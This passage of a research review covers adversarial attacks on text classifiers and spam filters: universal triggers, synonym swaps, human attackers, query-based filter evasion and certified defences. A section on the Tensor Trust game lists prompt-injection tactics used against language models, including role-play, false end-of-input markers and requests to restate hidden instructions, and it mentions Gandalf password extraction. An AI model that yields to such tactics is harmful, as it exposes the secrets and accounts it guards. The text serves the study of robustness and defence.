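SNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it or does neither. Adding the word "nobody" to the start of the second sentence cut one model's accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.49% to 0.03%. With the same change, another model classified 99.43% of those pairs as contradictions.

To see whether the dataset was responsible, Wallace and colleagues ranked words by their pointwise mutual information with each label:

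$$\text{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)}$$

This measure is zero if the word *w* is no more common under the label *c* than elsewhere, and high if the two often occur together. "Nobody" had the highest value for "contradiction". The researchers then ran the test in the other direction, taking words with high values straight from the dataset without searching the model. Adding "no", "tv" or "naked" cut accuracy on "follows" pairs to between 1.45% and 3.77%. "Nobody" and "no" may change what a sentence claims, but "tv" doesn't contradict anything. An attacker who has the training data can apparently find such words without querying the model.

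Triggers were much less effective on contradictory sentence pairs, lowering accuracy by about 8 to 19 points on average. Wallace and colleagues suspect that models use shared words to predict that one sentence follows from the other. A fixed trigger can't exploit this, because it would have to repeat different words for each pair.

Accidents of this kind explain less in reading comprehension, where a model answers a question by picking out a phrase from a paragraph. Wallace and colleagues put "new york", surrounded by words such as "where", in front of each paragraph, and the model gave "new york" as the answer to 46.7% of "where" questions. Surrounding the target answer with words of high mutual information instead worked only slightly better than inserting the answer alone. But when they cut every question down to "where?", the trigger succeeded every time. The model seems to have picked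 any phrase that could name a place, and the rest of the question prevented this only about half the time.

The early triggers were often gibberish. For sentiment, the search produced "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. A human reader would spot it at once. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) found triggers that read naturally and still worked, so such an attack doesn't need strange wording.

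### Synonyms that the filter does not score

In spam filtering, a weakness can come from the defender's choice of which words to count. Designers often keep only the most informative words, because a smaller filter is less likely to learn accidents of its training data. Li and Vorobeychik showed that this can leave the spammer with synonyms that have no effect on the score. Suppose a filter can choose from four words, with these invented frequencies:

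| Word | In spam | In honest mail | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| money | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| meeting | 2% | 30% | 28 points |
| cash | 25% | 5% | 20 points |
| agenda | 1% | 15% | 14 points |

A filter with room for two words keeps "money" and "meeting", which have the largest differences in frequency between spam and honest mail. This may barely reduce its accuracy on ordinary mail, because messages that mention cash usually mention money too. But a spammer can then write "cash" instead of "money" and remove the only evidence against the message while making the same offer. If the filter used all four words, the swap would raise the message's spam score, because "cash" is five times as common in spam as in honest mail and "money" only four times.

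Li and Vorobeychik trained four kinds of classifier on between 5 and 1,000 words from the Enron emails and then simulated an attacker. The classifiers usually needed more words to reach their lowest error with the attacker than without, even though the extra words raised the risk of overfitting.

Their simplest defence merges substitutes into one feature, so swapping "money" for "cash" doesn't change the classifier's input. On the Enron emails, this defence often beat two earlier filters based on Stackelberg games. It did relatively poorly on Ling-Spam, where an ordinary classifier already had a fairly low error rate.

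The second defence anticipates the attacker's changes during training. The program groups the spam into 100 typical messages, computes how a spammer limited in changes and test emails would disguise each one, and refits the filter to the disguised versions. It repeats this until no new disguises appear. A penalty on the size of the weights helps keep unnecessary words out of the filter. This method had lower error than all the alternatives on Enron, Ling-Spam and a set of internet advertisements, and it used more words when the attacker could send more test emails. However, as in Dalvi and colleagues' experiment, the test attacker followed the procedure the defender had assumed.

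### What the search rule contributes

A program that ranks words by importance changes important words because its programmers designed it to. If TextFooler mostly replaces words like "contrived" and leaves "the" alone, that partly reflects its ranking formula and the list of function words it is set not to change. The finding that attackers prefer small changes also partly reflects the program's design, since it discards large ones. The program's code specifies the knowledge, capability and objective that make up an attacker model, but how people choose their words is a separate question.

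The words an attack replaces also depend on the attack's rule. In Mozes and colleagues' study, the words that the genetic attack replaced typically occurred about 670 times in the training data, while those that PWWS replaced typically occurred about 1,000 times, even though both attacked the same model using the same reviews. Someone who saw only one set of attacks might describe the model's weak points differently from someone who saw only the other.

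We can still learn about the model if something stays fixed. Removing only the ranking showed that position matters. The words "tv" and "naked" are better evidence, because Wallace and colleagues predicted their effect from the dataset without using the search. It also helps to test whether an attack on one model works on others. The SNLI triggers did nearly as much damage to a model that the search had never used, as one would expect if the fault lies in shared training data. But when Jin and colleagues gave a second model IMDB reviews that had fooled the first, it still got 75% to 90% right, so most of those substitutions had exploited something particular to the first model.

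Some attacks may succeed because they change the text's meaning, not because the model is at fault. *BERT is Robust!* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) analysed four substitution attacks on BERT and concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks did not preserve the meaning of the text. Adding similar altered texts to the training data, along with a further processing step, cut the success rate below 5%. This seems to conflict with Jin and colleagues, whose judges gave altered and original film reviews an average similarity of 0.91 out of 1. The difference may be partly because Hauser and colleagues had people rate individual substitutions, while Jin and colleagues had them compare whole sentences. "Odoriferous" is a bad replacement for "sweet", but a reader would still take the review as praise. So the failure rate depends on whether the attacker has to preserve the meaning of every word or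 only the review's overall judgement. A spammer probably only needs the reader to understand the offer.

### Detecting and limiting substitutions in 2025 and 2026

*RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses ELECTRA, rather than word frequency, to detect attacks. ELECTRA is a ready-made language model trained to spot words that another model had swapped into ordinary sentences. RTD-Guard masks the five words ELECTRA rates most likely to be replacements, runs the classifier again, and flags the text if the probability of the predicted class shifts by more than about 0.3. It needs two queries to the classifier and no examples of attacks.

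Zhu and colleagues explain why repeating the attacker's importance ranking works less well for a defender than masking words that look out of place. The attacker ranked words by their effect on the original answer, but the defender sees only the text after the answer has changed. In an unaltered review, the most important words carry its meaning, so masking several of them also causes a large shift in the classifier's output and a false alarm. The words that look out of place in an unaltered text are often names or rare terms, which the classifier can usually do without.

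On film reviews, restaurant reviews and news, RTD-Guard's F1 was between 93.0% and 97.1% against four attacks on BERT, while the frequency-guided detector's was between 72.3% and 90.7%. The frequency-guided detector did worst against BAE, which uses a language model to suggest words that fit the context. This is a further sign that substitutes don't have to be rare to work. The attacks came from a 2022 benchmark, so they could not have been designed to evade RTD-Guard. An attacker who knew about RTD-Guard could also run ELECTRA, which is publicly available, and keep only the substitutes it doesn't flag.

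A certified defence aims for more than a good detection rate: a proof that no combination of permitted substitutions changes the prediction. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, start from a limit on how far substitutions can move each of the model's outputs:

$$|F_i(x')-F_i(x)| \le \sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j| + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|$$

Here δ is the change in the embeddings when *x* becomes *x′*. *M* bounds how strongly each number in the embeddings can affect an output, and *T* bounds how quickly that effect can change. If the correct class leads by 1.0 and no permitted change can move either class's score by more than 0.4, no permitted change can flip the prediction. Training penalizes both *M* and *T* so that no single word affects the score too much and no pair of changes has a large joint effect. The penalty on *T* covers the combinations that a greedy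 search tends to miss.

*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025), by Bouri and Saoud, penalised only *M*. This method kept BERT's accuracy on IMDB reviews at 90.6% under TextFooler, against 10.3% without a defence. Bouri and colleagues claim further gains of up to 23.4 points on smaller networks for their 2026 method, but the comparisons may not be like for like. On questions from Yahoo, one network had 63.3% accuracy on unaltered texts and 88.6% under PWWS. The second figure can be higher only because they attacked just the texts that the network had already classified correctly. The older method's 66.2% appears to come unchanged from the 2025 paper, which drew its test texts at random. If that figure counts all texts, the comparable figure for the new method is 0.633 × 0.886, or about 56%, which is worse.

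The percentages that Bouri and colleagues call "certified" accuracy measure how often the networks withstood three particular attack programs. They don't prove that no attack would succeed. One of the three, which searches over combinations of words, was supposed to be the hardest test, but on IMDB it did less damage to the defended networks than PWWS did.

The guarantee also covers only the replacement of words with near neighbours in a text of fixed length. It does not cover a spammer who adds "seminar" and "syntax" to the end of a message. Bouri and colleagues leave deleted words and other changes of length to future work.

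## How human attackers choose their words

Dalvi and colleagues' cost-minimising spammer and the attackers in the word-substitution experiments were all programs. People rely on their own vocabulary and lose patience after a few attempts, so the cost model may not describe them.

### Forty-three people against a film-review classifier

Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, gave people the same task as an attack program. They hired 43 workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker received four IMDb reviews and tried to make RoBERTa misclassify them as positive or negative. The researchers let the workers replace single words but not add or delete any, and told them to preserve the meaning and grammar.

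After every submission, the workers saw how the model's prediction had changed. The interface also coloured each word by its saliency, which is how much the model's confidence changes when a meaningless token replaces it.

The crowd workers fooled the model on 48.8% of 170 reviews. They had managed 86% in a practice task that let them ignore meaning and grammar, so having to preserve both accounts for much of the difficulty. Academic researchers with experience in language processing did worse than the crowd workers.

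Mozes and colleagues then ran four programs on the same reviews: TextFooler, the genetic attack, BAE and SememePSO. SememePSO picks substitutes that share basic units of meaning with the original word and searches over combinations of these substitutes.

| Attacker | Success rate | Successes that kept the sentiment | Words changed | Queries | Texts with added grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
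| People | 48.8% | 58% | 7.5% | 10.9 | 34.7% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 8.4% | 515 | 56.5% |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 6.9% | 3,558 | 37.1% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 4.0% | 293 | 92.4% |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 5.4% | 140,956 | 22.4% |

The columns for words changed and queries show averages over the successful texts that kept the sentiment. Separate groups of crowd workers rated the sentiment and naturalness of the texts, and a grammar checker counted the errors.

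The human attackers did worst at preserving the reviewer's opinion, with a score of 58%. Combined with their success rate, this means that only about 28% of their attempts both fooled the model and left the opinion intact, compared with about 92% for TextFooler. The interface may partly explain this, because it immediately showed the workers how each change affected the prediction, but nobody told them whether a reader would still think the review was negative.

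Among the successful texts that kept the sentiment, those written by people lost 0.50 points of naturalness on a five-point scale. TextFooler's lost 0.67, BAE's 0.20 and SememePSO's 0.17, while the genetic attack's gained 0.16. None of the differences between people and programs was statistically significant, but with at most about 50 human texts to compare, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

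Mozes and colleagues conclude that people are far more efficient than the programs because people needed only about 11 queries. This count leaves out the queries used to colour the words, which take one query per word, or about 200 for a typical IMDb review. Including them removes most of the advantage over BAE. The programs also weren't required to keep their queries low. Limiting them to the same small number, as Mozes and colleagues suggest for future work, would make the comparison fairer.

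### Which words they replaced

*Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin, 2022) reanalyzes these texts, keeping only those that preserved the sentiment. People and the four algorithms all tended to replace common words with rarer ones, but the difference in frequency was much smaller for people. The words people replaced were typically about 1.8 times as common in the training data as their substitutes, compared with about 12 times for TextFooler. The effect size (Cohen's *d*, the average difference divided by the spread) was 0.2 for people, 0.5 for the genetic attack and BAE, and 0.8 for TextFooler and SememePSO. Human attacks would therefore probably be harder to detect by looking for rare words.

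People also chose substitutes closer in meaning to the original words than every program did except the genetic attack. The average distance between the two words' embeddings was 0.47 for people and between 0.57 and 0.69 for the other three programs. Among the human texts, the average was 0.52 in those that fooled the model and 0.44 in those that didn't. This looks like the trade-off the cost model assumes, in which a change that shifts the score more also alters the message more.

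The results for saliency are harder to interpret. There was almost no correlation between a word's saliency and the order in which workers replaced it (−0.05), so they did not simply start with the most brightly coloured words. Reviews in which people had replaced more salient words were somewhat more likely to fool the model (*r* = 0.26), and such changes lowered its confidence slightly more (*r* = 0.12). This seems to show only that replacing salient words helps to fool the model, which could be true even if people had picked words at random, though Mozes and colleagues take it as a sign that people tend to use saliency.

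It can be reasonable for attackers to ignore the colours that mark salient words. "Dreadful" is salient in a negative review because it expresses the verdict, and any substitute that keeps its meaning is likely to be just as negative. An attacker who wants to preserve the meaning looks for the largest drop in score for the smallest change in meaning, and saliency doesn't measure change in meaning.

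Of the words people replaced, 22.9% expressed a sentiment, according to a standard word list. For the programs, the share ranged from 16.5% to 21.8%, and only BAE's difference from people was statistically significant. The gap was larger for the substitutes, where 20.7% of people's choices expressed a sentiment, compared with about 14% for TextFooler and the genetic attack and 4.3% for BAE. People seem to have often replaced one sentiment word with another, while BAE tended to use a neutral word.

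People preferred to change words near the beginning and end of a review, although their changes lowered the model's confidence about equally wherever they made them. Mozes and colleagues suggest that readers pay more attention to those parts. Workers may also have been unwilling to spend time searching the middle of a long review.

The model's confidence fell most in the first few rounds of changes and much less after about the sixth. An attacker trying to limit the number of changes might well stop there. But the workers had to submit at least 15 versions of each review before moving on, so the experiment can't show when they would have stopped by choice, which is the cost model's most distinctive prediction.

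### People and programs together

Comparing people with programs may not reflect how real attackers work. You and Lowd (2022) point out in *Towards Stronger Adversarial Baselines Through Human-AI Collaboration* that a typical spammer uses software to turn one message into many variants instead of writing each one by hand. They built an interface in which a person and an attack program share the work. In one mode, the program proposes up to five words to change, with a list of substitutes for each, and the person picks from the list or types something better. In another, the person edits freely while watching the saliencies update.

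One of their examples is a positive review of a road-trip film that mentions "Pabst Blue Ribbon beer". The program PWWS replaced "Blue" with "disconsolate", which changed the model's prediction to negative but left a phrase that made no sense. A person kept the program's choice of which word to replace but used "cheap" instead. The sentence then read normally, and the model still classified the review as negative, with 83% confidence.

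Over 532 texts, people working with a program fooled the model about as often as programs alone did, and more often than people working without help. Texts that a person had worked on scored higher for grammar and plausibility, and took fewer queries but more effort. The researchers, You and Lowd, wrote and rated all of these texts themselves as a pilot before recruiting anyone, so the scores are weak evidence. But the beer example shows that an attacker with a program can avoid the odd wording that makes many automated attacks easy to spot.

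### Respellings that people post

*Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee and colleagues, 2022) examines what people write when no researcher has given them a task. The team gathered over 18 million sentences from nine collections, including hateful comments and sensitive search queries, and extracted more than 600,000 respellings. Their program, ANTHRO, gives each word a code based on its sound, so "republican" and "republikan" match, and keeps the matches that are only a few letters apart. People repeat letters ("diiirty"), insert hyphens ("de-pres-sion"), use digits that look like letters ("mor0ns") and capitalise part of a word ("democRATs").

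Attack programs were a poor guide to how people respell offensive words. Le and colleagues had several programs respell five such words and checked which results at least 50 different Reddit commenters had used. TextBugger, which imitates human typing errors, had the highest share in use, at 126 of 244. The share was 1 of 31 for VIPER, which adds accents to letters, and none of 31 for DeepWordBug, which uses lookalike characters. When TextBugger respelled a list of over 3,000 offensive words, only 7.1% of the results appeared in 34 million news comments.

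A spelling corrector lowered TextBugger's average success rate by 14.7 percentage points but ANTHRO's by only 7.5, because people's respellings follow no fixed rules. Le and colleagues then trained BERT on human respellings from a separate collection of comments. ANTHRO succeeded 30% to 41% of the time against this model, compared with 60% to 65% against a BERT protected by spelling correction and other clean-up. Against a classifier that used only the sound of each word, it succeeded 2% to 15% of the time. But this classifier was robust only to the kind of respelling its designers expected. When the attacker could also use TextBugger's typos, attacks on it succeeded 86% of the time on toxic comments and 92% on cyberbullying.

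It is impossible to tell from the comments why anyone respelled a word. "DemocRATs" is an insult and "diiirty" adds emphasis, and both would make sense on a site with no filter. *CRYPTEXT* (2023), which presents a database of human-written respellings, accordingly counts a changed spelling as a perturbation whether or not it fools a model. Capital letters give a little evidence of motive. The version of BERT that Le and colleagues attacked ignores capitalization, so writing "democRATs" doesn't hide the word from it. Someone who writes it on a site with a filter that ignores capitals either misunderstands the filter or isn't trying to evade it.

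The code word "unalive", which people use online in place of "kill", neither sounds nor looks like the word it replaces, so a search by sound would miss it. The substitution obscures the message only for readers who don't know the code, and they may miss the point entirely. As the word spreads, more readers understand it, but so do more moderators. A fixed penalty per changed word doesn't account for what the audience knows or how that changes over time.

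### Games that pay for a working attack

Knowing the rewards makes it easier to judge whether an attacker chose well. *Tensor Trust* (2023) introduced an online game in which players protect a virtual bank account with written instructions to a language model and try to get into other players' accounts by sending messages to the model. Attackers see neither the instructions nor the access code. An attack succeeds only if the model's entire reply is "access granted". The attacker then takes 5% or 10% of the account's balance, depending on how the defender set it up. A failed attack earns the attacker nothing and the defender a small reward.

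Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, analysed the game's 563,349 attack records. Of these, 415,644 were attacks on other players and the rest were tests. Only 7.9% of the attacks on other players succeeded. The texts players most often copied from each other used role-play, long runs of repeated characters, false signs that the user's input had ended, or requests to restate the hidden instructions.

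Players could read every attack on their own account and use it against someone else. Within a week, they reused 10.0% of the attacks that had beaten them and 0.72% of those that had failed. In a near-miss, the model's reply began with "access granted" but continued past those words, so the attacker won nothing. A coder who didn't know the purpose of the study judged that 98% of these replies granted access at least partly. Yet players reused only 1.0% of near-misses, and after adjusting for the text, the defence and the sender, Chen and colleagues found no detectable difference in reuse between near-misses and ordinary failures. Players apparently copied attacks that had won, as a model of rational attackers would predict. But they were about as likely to try variants of a near-miss as variants of a success, so they may have thought near-misses were worth improving.

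The players look less rational in how often they wrote new texts. About three quarters of attacks used new texts, although texts that players were the first to submit succeeded 4.1% of the time, compared with 16.4% for texts they had received before first using them. Players may have failed to notice how well copying worked, but they may also have had good reasons to write their own. A new text takes only the time needed to type it, and players can still learn about the defence from a failure. Copied texts also become less effective when defenders respond to them. Of the breached players who returned within a week, 78% changed their defence, and in the cases where Chen and colleagues could compare, attacks of the same family then became 24.5 percentage points less successful against them relative to other defenders. The comparison between copied and new texts is also uneven, because many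 of the received texts had already worked and most of the new ones were untested.

Another possibility is that the players wanted something other than virtual money. When players reused an attack within a week, a third of the time they used it against the person who had sent it, possibly in revenge. Chen and colleagues suggest interviews to separate strategy from retaliation, curiosity and play, since the records contain only actions and outcomes. The same gap exists in Gandalf, a game in which players try to extract a password from a language model. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) labels attacks by whether they extracted the password, not by what the player intended. This makes success easy to measure, but a failed attempt could be a serious attack, a probe or a joke.

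### When a foolish text is the best choice

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, argues that an implausible story, such as the promise of a share of a West African fortune, may be an email scammer's best choice. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but every reply begins a long correspondence, and most people who reply to a plausible email will never send money. An implausible story discourages many of those people from replying.

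Suppose there are *N* people and a share *d* of them are viable, meaning that they would pay if the scammer pursued them. Each viable person brings a net gain of *G*, and each of the others wastes effort worth *C*. If the scammer pursues a share *t* of the viable people and a share *f* of the rest, the expected return is

$$E[R] = \bigl(d\,t\,G - (1-d)\,f\,C\bigr)\,N$$

Pursuing everybody pays only if *d*, the fraction of people who are viable, is greater than *C*/(*G* + *C*), where *G* is what a success brings in and *C* is what a failure costs. If 1% of people are viable, a success has to bring in more than 99 times what a failure costs.

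When viable people are rare, the scammer has to be choosy. In one of Herley's examples, a success is worth nine times the cost of a failure, and the scammer can tell a viable person from a non-viable one 90% of the time. If 10% of people are viable, the most profitable plan is to pursue 81.8% of them and 18.2% of everyone else. If only 1% are viable, it is to pursue about 34% of them and 1.3% of everyone else. A tenfold drop in viable people cuts the number of victims about 24-fold.

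The wording of the email can do this sorting for free. In the following invented case, each person who pays brings in $2,000 and each of the other replies wastes $50 worth of time:

| Email | Replies | People who pay | Gain | Wasted effort | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 1,000 | 20 | $40,000 | $49,000 | −$9,000 |
| Implausible | 50 | 12 | $24,000 | $1,900 | $22,100 |

The implausible email loses 8 of the 20 victims but turns the scammer's loss into a profit. Kantarcioglu and colleagues counted a lower response rate as a cost to the spammer. Here it is the main benefit, so a defender who used their cost would wrongly expect the scammer to send the more plausible email.

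Herley's argument doesn't depend on scammers knowing any of this, and he thinks they are more likely to find a profitable strategy by trial and error than by analysis. But the argument shows only that an implausible email can be the best choice. To show that it is, someone would have to send plausible and implausible versions, or find scammers who had, and count the replies and payments.

flyingpenguin's blog post *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* calls the argument circular and says that victims are not so much gullible as biased, with too much confidence in their ability to handle the situation. The point about bias does little to weaken the argument, because the formula works for any trait that makes people both answer an implausible email and pay. The argument would be circular if a reply were the only evidence of gullibility, but it depends on whether people who reply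 to the implausible email pay more often, which can be measured separately.

### Mistake, hidden cost or different aim

The scammer would have looked incompetent if Herley's model had left out the work of corresponding with people who reply. When an attacker doesn't do what a model predicts, the attacker may have reasoned badly, the model may have left out some of the attacker's work or expense, or the attacker may want something else. A single text is rarely enough to tell which explanation is right, but each predicts a different reaction when circumstances change.

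An attacker who reasons badly should improve with practice and feedback, and should switch when shown a better option. A scammer who had been sending the plausible email by mistake would change it after seeing the profits in the table. If a hidden cost explains the choice, the choice should change when the cost does. If software could handle the correspondence cheaply, scammers would no longer have a reason to put people off, and their emails should become more plausible. An attacker with a different aim may not respond to feedback or to a change in cost. If posters write "democRATs" just as often on a forum without moderation, they are probably not doing it to get past a filter.

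Experiments with crowd workers can show which substitutes ordinary speakers think of and how much feedback from the model helps, but they reveal less about what a spammer would find worth doing. Mozes and colleagues paid $12.40 for a job they expected to take less than an hour, but the main task alone took 111 minutes on average. Workers therefore had reason to settle for a careless but acceptable substitution, even if it could serve a real attacker badly. The rules also stopped workers from rephrasing sentences, which any spammer can do. In a practice task that let them write a whole review, they fooled the model 80% of the time.

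In a better test of the cost model, experimenters would pay people for each text that fools the classifier and still convinces a reader, deduct a little for every changed word, and let them stop at any time. If the model is right, doubling the deduction should lead people to change fewer words and give up on more of the difficult reviews. If it made no difference, the model would be wrong about people even when the experimenter set the costs.

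## What attacker and defender know about each other

An attacker can weigh the drawbacks of each change perfectly and still choose one that the filter blocks, because most spammers can't look up what a filter lets through. Providers, in turn, can't look up what a spammer hopes to gain. Dalvi and colleagues' game assumes that both sides have this information. Without that assumption, the model predicts different attacks, and the defender has to prepare for more than one.

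### Learning a filter from yes-or-no answers

Lowd and Meek give the spammer a spam message that the filter blocks, an honest message that it delivers, and a test account that shows whether any other message arrives. The spammer never sees a score. The goal is a message that gets through at the lowest cost:

$$\text{MAC}=\min_{x\,:\,c(x)=0} a(x), \qquad a(x)=\sum_i a_i\,|x_i-x_i^{a}|$$

Here *c*(*x*) = 0 means the filter delivers the message *x*. The message *xᵃ* is the sales pitch the spammer would send without a filter, and *a_i* is the cost of changing word *i*. MAC stands for minimal adversarial cost. If every *a_i* is 1, *a*(*x*) is the number of words the spammer adds or disguises.

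The cost ratio is the cost of the message the spammer finds divided by the MAC. A spammer who makes six changes when four would do has a ratio of 1.5. Lowd and Meek study which filters let a spammer always keep this ratio below some constant, using a number of test messages that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. For some filters this is impossible. If a filter delivered only two exact messages, which would make it useless for email, a spammer who had the higher-cost one could need exponentially many guesses to find the other.

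A spammer can learn much more about a linear filter, in which each word adds a fixed weight to the score. If the inputs could vary continuously, the spammer could estimate every weight by adjusting one input at a time until the decision changed. But a word is either present or absent, and Lowd and Meek prove that even determining whether a given word can ever affect the decision is NP-complete. A word with a small weight can change the decision only if some combination of other words brings the score very close to the threshold, and there are too many combinations to check.

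The search doesn't require the shares. The spammer starts from the honest message and treats every difference between it and the sales pitch as a change. The spammer undoes any change that turns out to be unnecessary, then tries to replace two of the remaining changes with a single new one, and repeats both steps until neither helps.

The filter from the beginning blocks any message that scores above 2.5, so it blocks the pitch "Cheap meds online, order today", which scores 4.5. Suppose the spammer starts from the honest message "Thursday meeting minutes", which scores −3.0 and differs from the pitch by eight words. The spammer puts back "cheap", "meds", "online", "order" and "today" one at a time, and the message still gets through, with a score of 1.5. Taking out "Thursday" raises the score to 2.3, which also gets through. Taking out either "meeting" or "minutes" gets the message blocked,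 so those two words remain as the only changes to the pitch. The spammer then looks for a single change to replace both. Respelling "cheap" isn't enough, but respelling "meds" is. After ten test messages, the spammer has arrived at "Cheap m3ds online, order today". Someone who knew the whole table of shares would choose the same message, but the spammer found it without learning any of the shares.

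Lowd and Meek prove that this search never ends with more than twice the minimum number of changes. If it did, the best disguise would need fewer than half as many changes, so its most effective change would have to lower the score by more than the spammer's two least effective changes combined. The spammer could then have replaced those two with that one, and the search would not have stopped.

### What the search found on Hotmail

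Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters, a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy model, on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled as spam or legitimate. Both add up a weight for each word, but the maximum entropy model learns the weights jointly. They set both filters to block 10% of legitimate mail. The simulated spammer could change words from a list of 23,000 dictionary words, the 1,000 most common English words in the training data, or 1,000 random ones. Each row of the table covers 1,000 runs, excluding those in which the search failed to start.

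| Filter and word list | Changes, median (max.) | Cost ratio, median (max.) | Queries, median (max.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, dictionary | 23 (723) | 1.136 (1.5) | 261,000 (6,472,000) |
| Naive Bayes, common | 34 (761) | 1.105 (1.5) | 25,000 (656,000) |
| Naive Bayes, random | 31 (759) | 1.120 (1.5) | 23,000 (755,000) |
| Max. entropy, dictionary | 10 (49) | 1.167 (1.5) | 119,000 (646,000) |
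| Max. entropy, common | 12 (72) | 1.108 (1.5) | 10,000 (95,000) |
| Max. entropy, random | 12 (64) | 1.158 (1.5) | 9,000 (78,000) |

The search came much closer to the optimum than guaranteed. In over half of the runs it was within 17% of the minimum cost, and it never exceeded the minimum by more than 50%. The maximum entropy filter was easier to beat because it had more words with large weights, so a few changes had more effect.

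However, an attack with a low ratio may not be worthwhile. With the values Dalvi and colleagues used, a gain of 20 and a cost of 1 per word, the median disguise against the naive Bayes filter would cost more than it gained, even with the full dictionary. The ratio also doesn't account for testing. At one message per second, 261,000 tests take three days, and a provider might notice an account that receives nothing else. On a poster about the work, Lowd and Meek nevertheless call the number of queries reasonable and suggest sending them in parallel. They add that the search was designed to be easy to analyse, and that a spammer with some knowledge of email could manage with far fewer queries.

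The figures also exclude the 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and the 27.6% of runs against maximum entropy in which the search never started. In these runs, swapping words in the body never changed the decision, presumably because other parts of the email determined it. Lowd and Meek expect that a real spammer could usually avoid this problem by starting from a different pair of messages.

### An attacker with practice

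This spammer starts again with every new message, but a professional would remember what worked. In *Know Thine Enemy*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) built XARELLO, a program that practises on a classifier before attacking it. They were thinking of established misinformation operations, which can learn from a platform's moderation over years.

XARELLO uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to prefer those that earn rewards. Each action replaces one word or word fragment with one of 20 candidates. The reward is 1 if the classifier changes its decision, and otherwise the amount by which the classifier's probability moves towards the wrong answer. The attacker therefore needs access to the classifier's probabilities, unlike Lowd and Meek's spammer. A neural network learns to estimate the value of every possible replacement in a given text. During training,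 XARELLO makes five attempts on each text, with up to five replacements per attempt, and goes through the training texts 20 times. Przybyła and colleagues then freeze the network and use it on new texts.

They tested it on four tasks against three classifiers. The results for BERT are typical. BERT-ATTACK is an earlier program that also replaces words with suggestions from a language model but doesn't learn from one text to the next.

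| Task | XARELLO without practice | XARELLO with practice | BERT-ATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 86.2%, 74 queries | 99.5%, 7 queries | 77.0%, 147 queries |
| Propaganda in sentences | 76.9%, 90 queries | 96.2%, 30 queries | 69.7%, 80 queries |
| Rumours in threads | 33.3%, 764 queries | 43.6%, 632 queries | 43.9%, 774 queries |
| Bias in news articles | 56.0%, 600 queries | 58.3%, 564 queries | 96.5%, 648 queries |

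The percentages are attack success rates. Practice helped a lot on short texts, and the altered claims stayed closer in meaning to the originals than BERT-ATTACK's did, by an automatic measure. Gemma, a newer language model with 2 billion parameters, was no safer. On fact-checking, XARELLO fooled it 99.5% of the time with an average of 7 queries. Practice helped little with news articles, which often fill the model's whole input. Five replacements rarely change the decision on a text that long, so XARELLO had few successes to learn from.

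Przybyła and colleagues argue that a platform is more likely to tolerate five similar posts in a row than 133. But these counts leave out the queries the attacker makes during practice. For fact-checking, practice involves 20 passes over 3,200 texts, with 5 to 25 replacements per text each time, which comes to between 320,000 and 1.6 million queries. Even at the lower figure, the attacker would have to post about 2,300 altered claims before using fewer queries overall than BERT-ATTACK. That might suit a large operation but not an occasional poster.

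Readers also might not accept the altered texts. When Przybyła and colleagues read 67 successful attacks on BERT, they found that XARELLO relied heavily on replacing parts of words, which often produced non-words such as "hypoclipically" for "hypocritically". It had also learned to put "new" or "big" in place of more emotive words.

Most robustness tests attack each text from scratch, which can make a defence look better than it is. On the fact-checking task, BERT withstood 14% of attacks when the attacker had not practised, and a limit of 20 tries per text would have looked like a serious obstacle. After the attacker practised, BERT withstood only 0.5%, and the average attack needed well under 20 tries. A fairer test would let the attacker practise on the defended model within a stated budget, and report the practice queries along with the others. It should still include ordinary search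 programs, since one of them, BERT-ATTACK, did far better on news articles.

The defender's best response may be to change the model often enough that the attacker's experience goes out of date. Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge that the value of practice depends on how often a platform updates its classifier, but they did not retrain the classifiers between practice and attack. Lowd and Meek also left open whether knowing the current filter would help at all against later versions.

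### A defender unsure of the attacker's aim

A provider may face both pill sellers and password thieves, who value different messages. Roussillon and Loiseau, in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, model this as a Bayesian game, in which the defender does not know which type of attacker it faces but has a probability for each. An attacker of type *i* gains *U_i^u*(*v*) if message *v* gets through and loses *U_i^d*(*v*) if the filter blocks it. The defender's payoff from an attack is the negative of the attacker's, and the defender also loses something for each honest message it blocks.

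The defender can let chance decide whether to block a message, so what matters is π(*v*), the probability of blocking *v*. Roussillon and Loiseau show that the best filter follows from a few numbers. The defender sets a cap *G_i* on the average gain of each type and then blocks each message just often enough to enforce all the caps:

$$\pi_G(v)=\max\Bigl\{0,\ \max_i \frac{U_i^{u}(v)-G_i}{U_i^{u}(v)+U_i^{d}(v)}\Bigr\}$$

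In this invented case, a pill seller and a phisher (someone who tricks people into revealing passwords) can each send one of four messages and lose nothing if the filter blocks it. The cap is 2 for the seller and 5 for the phisher.

| Message | Worth to seller | Worth to phisher | Probability of blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loud advert | 5 | 1 | 60% |
| Plain advert | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Urgent bank notice | 1 | 20 | 75% |
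| Mild bank notice | 1 | 5 | 0 |

A loud advert gets through 40% of the time, so it earns the seller 2 on average, the same as a plain one. The phisher gets 5 on average from either kind of bank notice. Neither now has a reason to prefer the more harmful message.

The defender's beliefs about aims come in when choosing the caps, which should make this as large as possible:

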